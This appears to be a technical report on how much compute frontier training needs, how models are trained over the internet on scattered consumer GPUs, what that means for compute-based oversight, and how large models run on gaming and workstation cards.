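Suppose a developer completes one run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year on RTX 5090s. Its research would keep about 170,000 cards busy all year at Puro-2B's speed, or about 520,000 at a third of that speed, if it had OpenAI's ratio. The figures would be about 73,000 and 220,000 with MiniMax's ratio. These ratios compare spending rather than FLOP, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Many experiments are also small and independent, which makes them easier than final runs to spread over weakly connected cards.

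Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can learn from published work, train on the output of stronger models or know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Reinforcement learning raises the number of cards needed for the final run itself. In this stage the model generates attempts at tasks, and this inference usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a fifth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, that part would take about 79,000 RTX 5090s for 90 days. The rest would take 54,000 at Puro-2B's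 speed.

Gaming cards are somewhat better suited to generating attempts than to pretraining. The speed of generation often depends on memory bandwidth. The H200 has 2.7 times the RTX 5090's bandwidth, compared with 4.7 times its arithmetic speed. The cards also need to exchange less data during generation if the model fits on a small group of them.

Frontier developers now spend far more in total than a single training run costs. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By Denain and Wu's formula, a 10²⁶ run on data-center GPUs costs between $120 million and $560 million, or 1 to 6% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers.

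### Better algorithms

Better algorithms also reduce the number of cards needed, and Puro-2B is a small example. In the second phase of training, the team ordered the texts in each dataset from lower to higher quality and averaged six late versions of the model. The team estimates that the same score would have cost 2.4 times as much with randomly ordered texts and no averaging. The estimate extends a curve fitted to cheaper runs, and nobody knows whether the gain would be as large for a frontier model.

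The next table starts from 201,000 cards, the number needed for 10²⁶ FLOP at 64 TFLOP/s per card. The middle columns show how many cards would be needed to reach the same capability if algorithms became three or ten times more efficient each year, a range based on Epoch AI's estimates. The last column assumes that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch has measured since 2020. All columns assume that card speed stays the same.

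| Years from now | Same capability, threefold gain | Same capability, tenfold gain | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201,000 | 201,000 | 201,000 |
| 1 | 67,000 | 20,100 | 1 million |
| 2 | 22,300 | 2,010 | 5 million |

The last column may be too high, since Anthropic set performance records with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent capability gains to better algorithms. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

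Owners of gaming cards would not necessarily benefit from every improvement. Companies keep many methods secret, and some methods, such as spreading a mixture-of-experts model's experts over many GPUs, depend on fast links between them.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 20,000 RTX 5090s at 64 TFLOP/s each, together drawing 12 megawatts.

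On LessWrong, backslashN argued that the disclosure is bad news for proposals to slow AI by monitoring computing power. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that authorities monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous capabilities take less computing than expected, smaller unmonitored clusters could become a threat sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing those capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the methods developed in 2026 are three times as efficient, an equivalent model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. With RTX 5090s running at 64 TFLOP/s, the cluster would shrink from about 600,000 cards to 200,000, which would still draw more than 100 megawatts.

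## Training over the internet on scattered consumer cards

Owners of gaming cards could in principle train a large model together over the internet, without building a cluster at all. The obstacle is the speed of their connections. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated how long ordinary data-parallel training would take over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example was DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. For every update, each computer has to send and receive a 32-bit gradient for each parameter:

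2 × 671×10⁹ × 32 bits / 60×10⁶ bits per second ≈ 8 days

At 8 days per update, the run would take about 5,000 years. Such computers could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes.

Developers have long been able to train smaller models over the internet on consumer cards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that volunteers completed in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-center GPU. Each volunteer's computer held the whole model. For larger models, developers synchronize the computers less often, send less data each time, or split the model between computers.

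### Synchronizing rarely

The best-known way to synchronize less often is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*. Each node, which can be one computer or a whole data center, has its own copy of the model. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All nodes start with the same weights, θ.
2. Node i trains on its own text for H updates, using a variant of Adam, and ends up with weights θᵢ.
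3. The node sends out the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes average the differences from all k nodes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to θ, and the next round starts from the result:

u ← 0.9u + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9u)

Here η is a step size and u is a running total in which older differences count less. With η = 1 and no running total, the new θ would be the average of the nodes' weights. The running total speeds up movement in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

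With H = 500, the nodes exchange data 500 times less often, which would cut Epoch's 5,000 years to about ten. Douillard and colleagues tested this setting with eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of text with a batch eight times the usual size. But a single node that used the same total computing to make eight times as many updates reached 14.72. Adding nodes also brought diminishing returns, as going from 16 to 64 quadrupled the computing but barely changed the perplexity.

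*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the drop in efficiency more directly by keeping the total amount of training text fixed. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was at H = 30 than with ordinary data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
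| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that a developer needs 1.5 times as much computing to get the same result on eight nodes as on one. If every further eightfold increase in nodes raises the requirement by another factor of 1.5, training on 10,000 nodes would take about six times as much computing as training in one place.

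That may be too pessimistic for large models, because the penalty shrinks as models grow. Comparing the losses of neighboring model sizes suggests that the penalty for using eight nodes is a factor of about 1.6 at 180 million parameters but only 1.3 at 2.4 billion. However, home connections need a much larger H than 30, and 10,000 nodes is a long extrapolation from eight.

### Sending less data

Nodes can also compress what they send. They can use fewer bits per number, or send only the largest numbers and save the rest for later. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, does both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Covenant-72B*, a training run with 72 billion parameters. Out of every 4,096 numbers, a node sends the 64 largest, each with a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position. Compared with sending all of them at 32 bits, the saving is

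(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The node keeps everything it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes eventually get sent.

Even so, a node in the Covenant run had to upload about 2 GB per round and download as much from each of up to 19 others. Lidin and colleagues report that this took 70 seconds, with each node limited to 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down, but at those speeds the upload alone would take over two minutes and the downloads about ten. The reported time would make more sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher and far beyond most home connections.

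### Splitting the layers between computers

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every node to hold a full copy of the model. For DeepSeek-V3, the training state alone takes up almost 11 terabytes. Pluralis Research, a company that organizes open training runs, therefore uses pipeline parallelism, in which each computer holds only a few layers. The computers must then send activations over the internet for every piece of text. In Pluralis's 2026 model, the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens take up 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbps connection.

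Pluralis reduces this about a hundredfold by changing the model itself. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total of d numbers per token. Pluralis builds the matrix W that produces each output as

W = Z Uᵀ

where U is a d × k table that all the computers share, and training adjusts Z. Every output is then a combination of the same k patterns. The sender transmits k coefficients per token instead of d numbers, and the receiver uses U to rebuild the full activations exactly. In the 2026 model, d is 5,120 and k is about 51. The price is a less flexible model, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the roughly 12 billion it would have without the constraint.

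This approach works better for larger models. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between computers but quadruples the arithmetic, so each unit of computing needs half as much bandwidth. Fixed network delays also matter less, since each computer works longer on each text. But larger models may need more stages, and each extra stage adds a trip over the internet.

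### Pluralis's open runs

Pluralis held its first large public run, Node-0, in 2025. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 active participants trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. Many had connections slower than 100 Mbps. The run lasted over three weeks and covered 36 billion tokens. The loss fell to 2.75, tracking that of a comparison run at a single site.

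Computers that held the same layers had to average their gradients, which they compressed 64-fold, but the averaging often failed. When a computer dropped out partway through, the others kept their own values for its share, and at times a computer averaged with only 10% of its peers. The copies of the layers therefore drifted apart, which Pluralis corrected by averaging a small part of the weights every five updates. The software also initially sent work to new computers first to measure their speed, which left faster cards idle when the newcomers were slow.

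The run took about 1.6×10²¹ FLOP, a tenth as much as Puro-2B. Averaged over three weeks, that is less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what five RTX 5090s delivered in Puro-2B's cluster. The 1,700 GPUs were probably not all online at once, but they still delivered far less compute than they would have in a local cluster. The model was trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual minimum.

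The next run, Pluralis-8B, was much more efficient. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using 3.1×10²² FLOP, 19 times as much as Node-0. Computers no longer waited for each other to average gradients. Instead, they averaged 5% of their weights in the background every 20 updates, so each weight was averaged once every 400 updates. Throughput stayed near 170,000 tokens per second while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of peak GPU speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

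The final loss was slightly higher than in a reference run carried out in one place, but the reference run covered less than half the training. Both runs used the same compressed model and partial averaging, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable computers but not of compression.

Pluralis-8B was also less of a home-computer project than it may seem:

- Only 55% of the 330 contributing machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a server card that had become the most common model by late June.
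- Contributors needed at least 24 GB of card memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a 200 Mbps download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, which suggests that many were servers.
- At most about 60 contributors took part at a time. Pluralis ran 44 machines of its own, including all those for the first and last parts of the model. If all 44 had the same card as those at the two ends, which matches the RTX Pro 6000 in speed, Pluralis provided more than half of the run's peak computing power.

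More bandwidth than the minimum did not help contributors work faster. Those with long network delays completed about 40% less work than those with the shortest, partly because they tended to have slower cards.

### Larger runs on data-center GPUs

The largest models trained over the internet have used groups of data-center GPUs. Prime Intellect, a startup, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes. The nodes used DiLoCo with 8-bit compression, alternating about 38 minutes of training with about 8 minutes of synchronization. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in the Covenant run to bring at least eight B200s, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round.

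| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Contributors' hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6×10²¹ | consumer-grade GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1×10²² | gaming, workstation and server cards |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ | B200s or larger systems |

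In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, and LLaMA-2 was by then several generations behind the frontier. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

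Anyone could join the Covenant run, so the organizers had to guard against participants who sent useless or harmful updates. A program called Gauntlet applied a sample of the updates to the model and checked whether the model's loss fell. It also checked whether an update lowered the loss more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

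### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most participants only generate attempts and never compute gradients, so they have little to send. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds. The 16-bit gradients of a model with 32 billion parameters are 64 GB, which would take more than two hours to upload on the same connection.

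Kryś and colleagues note that a model can make 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass at this stage. The ratio is high because generating text takes a separate forward pass for every token, while one backward pass covers a whole text. The ratio does not mean that generation takes 1,000 times as much arithmetic.

Participants need regular copies of the updated model. Downloading a 64 GB copy takes 12 minutes at 703 Mbps, the median speed in the Pluralis-8B run. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, participants keep generating attempts with a version a few updates old while the next one downloads.

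Prime Intellect used this method to make INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and generating attempts used four times as much computing as the training. Epoch does not break the nodes down by type of GPU, so the share of consumer cards is unclear. In 16-bit form, the model and its working memory are too large for two RTX 5090s but fit on one RTX Pro 5500. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though scattered training may not be the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in one place.

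### Could scattered training catch up?

In its December 2025 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, around mid-2031.

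The largest runs have grown more slowly recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which was trained about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Pluralis's runs on smaller cards grew about as fast as Epoch's trend, but from a much lower level.

Epoch doubts that such projects can gather enough hardware, and compares them with two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 100 days that would amount to 2×10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. Covenant's published settings imply a speed of about 7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so Folding@home was about 35 times larger. (Epoch put the speed of Covenant's network at 9×10¹⁷, which would make the difference less than threefold.)

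The comparison understates what volunteers could supply today, because Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs averaged only about 8 TFLOP/s each, according to Kryś and colleagues. The same number of RTX 5090s, run at 20% of their BF16 peak as Pluralis's contributors roughly managed, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But protein simulations split into jobs that exchange little data, and no one has trained a model on anything close to 280,000 scattered cards. If the loss of efficiency grows as Epoch expects, most of that computing would be wasted.

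Epoch's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site large enough for a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic alone spends $30 billion on computing and infrastructure in about nine months at its current rate. Bitcoin pays its miners for their work, but an AI network would need another source of money. It also couldn't use existing mining machines, since they can only mine.

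From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says growth could continue at the current rate for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would by then be near 5×10²⁸ FLOP, still well ahead of even the Bitcoin-sized run. Epoch's figures therefore support its conclusion that scattered training is unlikely to catch up this decade more strongly than its text suggests.

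The gap is smaller if the frontier is closer to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests for most of its 2026 models. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of that much compute, or 1/21 of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in training runs over the internet grows fivefold a year, a run would pass that threshold in early 2028.

### What scattered training means for oversight

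Kryś and colleagues argue that scattered training weakens forms of oversight that rely on large sites. They distinguish distributed training, in which one company uses several sites, from decentralized training, in which many people contribute and no one is in charge. Infrequent synchronization makes either kind harder to recognize from network traffic. A government would also have no one it could order to stop a fully decentralized run, because the remaining computers would reorganize and carry on whenever some dropped out.

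No run has reached that point. Every computer in the Pluralis-8B run needed a digital credential from a server that Pluralis controlled, and the company could shut out a contributor by not renewing the credential. Pluralis also ran the model's first and last layers, which it could not train without. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. A government could have stopped either run by acting against a few organizations.

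The main reply to concerns about oversight is that computing power remains scarce, however developers connect it. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, made this case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments can follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies could share information to catch customers who split a run between them. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said in the same article that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible. In a later analysis, Epoch was more optimistic about the technology but agreed that amassing the computing power is the harder problem.

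Heim and Pilz's argument is weaker for a buyer who can acquire consumer or workstation cards in bulk, because that buyer need not be one of those dozen companies. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over 100 sites would take about 2.5 times as much computing as the same run in one place. It would therefore need about 160,000 to 490,000 RTX 5090s instead of 67,000 to 201,000. The cards at each site would draw only one to three megawatts, far less than the sites that governments find easy to spot, but the purchase would be much larger and harder to hide.

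## Running large models on consumer cards

Consumer cards are much better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single RTX 5090. Its training state usually takes up 512 GB.

### Reading the prompt and producing the answer

In the first phase of inference, prefill, the model reads the prompt. The card has the whole text from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens together. It loads each layer's weights from memory once and applies them to every token, and the speed of its arithmetic determines how long this takes. With a 32-billion-parameter model, an 8,000-token prompt takes

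2 × 32×10⁹ × 8,000 ≈ 5.1×10¹⁴ FLOP

or 2.4 seconds at the RTX 5090's BF16 peak and 0.3 seconds at its FP4 peak.

In the second phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The card has to read every active weight from memory again for each token, but it uses the weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so for a single user

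tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 GB/s, so with 16 GB of weights it can produce at most 112 tokens per second. At that speed it performs about 7 TFLOP/s, or 3% of its BF16 peak. The same calculation gives a limit of 300 tokens per second for an H200 and 87 for an RTX Pro 5500, which has more memory than the RTX 5090 but reads it more slowly.

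Real speeds are somewhat lower than the limit. The model page *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports 80.6 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 for a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that Alibaba released in August 2026. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so the model takes up about 15.2 GB. The limit for a model of that size on this card is 118 tokens per second, and the card reached about two-thirds of it.

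Speculative decoding can exceed this limit. A small model, here 1.41 GB, drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps only the tokens it would have produced itself, so the output stays the same. This raised the speed to 155.8 tokens per second because each read of the weights yielded more than one token.

### Fewer bits per weight

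Quantization converts a trained model's weights to fewer bits. In NVFP4, each weight becomes 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a scale shared by its block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.044 becomes 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) compared three formats on an RTX 5090, using Qwen3-8B, an older Alibaba model, with eight simultaneous requests and 8,000-token prompts.

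| Format | Tokens per second, all requests | Wait for first token | Watt-hours per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 260 | 1.54 seconds | 403 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 314 | 1.03 seconds | 325 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit weights and arithmetic) | 411 | 0.45 seconds | 239 |

NVFP4 shortened the wait for the first token the most, because prefill speed depends on arithmetic. It lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics by about 2 percentage points, and those of Google's Gemma3-12B by about 4. When the arithmetic stayed at 16 bits, Gemma3-12B's mathematics score fell by only half a point.

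Going well below 4 bits can reduce accuracy further. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested Bonsai 2, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that fits into 7.2 GB, or about 2 bits per weight. On an RTX 3090, it ran 1.8 times as fast as a 4-bit version but got only 12 of 47 items right on a routing test, while the 4-bit version got 19. All the additional errors were in one field of the answer, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

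### The key-value cache

To choose the next token, a model compares it with all the earlier ones. The card stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention layer, so it does not have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text:

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers. Only 16 of them use ordinary attention, with 4 key-value heads of size 256, and the other 48 keep a record of fixed size. At 8 bits per number, the key-value cache takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 bytes per token, or 8.6 GB for the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. The cache and the weights together take about 24 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090. If all 64 layers used ordinary attention, the cache alone would take 34 GB.

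The card also has to read the cache for every new token. At full context, this lowers the limit for Qwen3.8-27B from 118 to about 75 tokens per second. Storing the cache in fewer bits makes it smaller and faster to read. Knoop and Holtmann cite tests in which an 8-bit cache preserved more than 99% of accuracy. *NVFP4 vs FP8 KV Cache on RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a 4-bit version that holds even more text.

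Servers can reuse the cache when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. This matters a lot for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. The blog post *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) gives one day's figures for a home server with two RTX 5090s running Qwen3.8-27B. The model received 224 million prompt tokens and wrote 2.25 million. The server found 182 million of the prompt tokens in its cache, which left about 19 prompt tokens to process for each token written.

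### Serving several users from one card

A card that decodes for one user leaves its arithmetic units almost idle. With batching, it reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for each of n users:

total tokens per second ≤ n × bandwidth / (weight bytes + n × cache bytes per user)

With Qwen3.8-27B and 8,000 tokens of text per user, each user's cache takes 0.26 GB. An RTX 5090 could produce at most 116 tokens per second for one user, or about 2,430 for 32 users (76 each). Serving 32 users instead of one would therefore raise total output 21-fold and slow each user by about a third. The slowdown is larger in practice. When Knoop and Holtmann raised the number of simultaneous requests from 16 to 64 with Qwen3-8B, total output rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second and each user's speed fell by half.

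The memory left for caches limits how many users a card can serve. An RTX 5090 has about 17 GB left after loading Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, enough for roughly 60 users. An RTX Pro 5500 has about 69 GB left, enough for about 260.

### Models that do not fit on one card

Mixture-of-experts models produce tokens quickly for their size, because the card reads only the experts that each token uses. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits, the card reads 1.5 GB per token, so memory bandwidth limits an RTX 5090 to about 1,200 tokens per second. Fixed delays keep real speeds far below such limits. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports about 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s for Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines model that also uses about 3 billion parameters per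 token. Even with 8-bit weights, the limit for a single RTX 3090 would be about 310 tokens per second.

All of the experts still have to be somewhere in memory. The table gives the number of cards needed to hold the weights at 4 bits. This count excludes any cache and the block scales, which add about an eighth to the size of the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 5500 | H200 |
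|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Largest Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 38 | 15 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | 17 | 10 |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July. Buying sixteen RTX 5090s to run a trillion-parameter model would cost about $123,000 at the November price, and the cards would draw 9.2 kilowatts at full power. Eight RTX Pro 5500s would cost about $91,000 and hold the same model with 170 GB to spare. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) describes GLM 5.2 running on a server with eight RTX Pro 6000s.

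A cheaper way is to keep the experts in the host computer's memory. The card handles attention and the other parts that every token uses, and the host processor does the arithmetic for the chosen experts. Host memory is much slower than the card's own memory. GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, or 20 GB at 4 bits, so a desktop that reads 100 GB/s from ordinary memory could produce about 5 tokens per second, and a server with 400 GB/s about 20. Reading a long prompt involves nearly all the experts. If the card does that work, it first has to load 372 GB over PCIe, which takes an RTX 5090 about 6 seconds.

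Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way with a single RTX 4090. At 4 bits, the weights alone would take 374 GB of host memory, far more than most desktops have. The setup might be fast enough for one user's occasional questions, but it would be too slow for a service with many users.

### How far consumer hardware lags the frontier

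In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's only updated figures since then cover open-weight models of all sizes, most of which need several cards or a server. It found that the best of these models had trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, since January 2026. The lag was about three months in October 2025. The lag in cyberattack skills was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

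The best models for a single card have improved quickly during 2026. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |

The report says Qwen4-35B-A3B runs in 18 GB of memory, which matches 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each. But Qwen's download page for the model lists 57 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, these would take 28.5 GB, which just fits on an RTX 5090.

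Osman predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027. He relies on a published study in which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halved every three and a half months. If an RTX 5090 has room for about 50 billion parameters, GLM 5.2's 744 billion would have to halve almost four times, which would take about 14 months at that rate and fits his prediction. But the study tested raw pretrained models on knowledge, mathematics and short programs, so the trend may not hold for long tasks.

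### Benchmarks and long tasks

Qwen's published scores for two generations of its 27-billion-parameter model show how much of the difference in ability tests with short questions can miss. The last column gives scores for Claude Opus 4.6. Knoop and Holtmann still listed Opus 4.5 as a frontier model in January 2026, so Opus 4.6 was at most about seven months old when Qwen3.8-27B came out.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Opus 4.6 |
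|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 13.3 | 42.2 | – |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The two Qwen models score almost equally on science questions, but the newer one scores three times as high on DeepSWE. Judging the older model by its science score would have badly overestimated its ability as an agent. Qwen3.8-27B comes within about 5 points of Opus 4.6 on the two public agent tests with results for both, and it leads on CoWorkBench, which Qwen designed. It also scores 8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, but Qwen had corrected faulty tasks and apparently used Anthropic's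 published score for Opus instead of retesting it.

Independent tests suggest a larger gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. A model can also do well on benchmarks and poorly in use. Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, according to Botmonster Tech, but ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work, where Inkling read the code without editing any files.

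Larger open models do better at long tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. But they thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which drew much attention in January 2025. In late 2026, someone who wants to automate long tasks therefore more often needs a server full of workstation cards than one gaming card.

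### Serving costs

The cost of serving many users depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and on having enough memory for their caches. The table compares what $1,000 buys. The H100 price of $25,000 is the minimum that Knoop and Holtmann give, and none of the prices include a server.

| Card | Price | GB/s per $1,000 | GB of memory per $1,000 | GB/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, launch price | $1,999 | 896 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
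| RTX 5090, November 2026 | $7,680 | 233 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | $11,400 | 123 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 134 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 had almost seven times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H100. At the November price, it has 1.7 times as much. Per dollar, the RTX Pro 5500 offers slightly less bandwidth than the H100 but more than twice as much memory, so it suits large models with few users. Bandwidth per dollar varies less among rented cards. At the August 2026 rental prices in the Puro-2B report, $1 an hour buys about 950 GB/s on an RTX Pro 6000, 1,030 on an H100 and 1,200 on an H200.

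Data-center GPUs have a clearer advantage in energy. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Knoop and Holtmann got up to 6,894 from an RTX 5090 with Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's models use 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-8B only 8.2 billion, so the GB200 GPU did almost nine times as much work, measured as tokens multiplied by parameters used per token. It draws up to 1,200 watts, about four times the 309 watts measured on the RTX 5090, so it did a little over twice as much work per unit of energy. The comparison is rough because the RTX 5090 benefited from much shorter prompts but also had to process them, which separate GPUs did in the LMSYS test.

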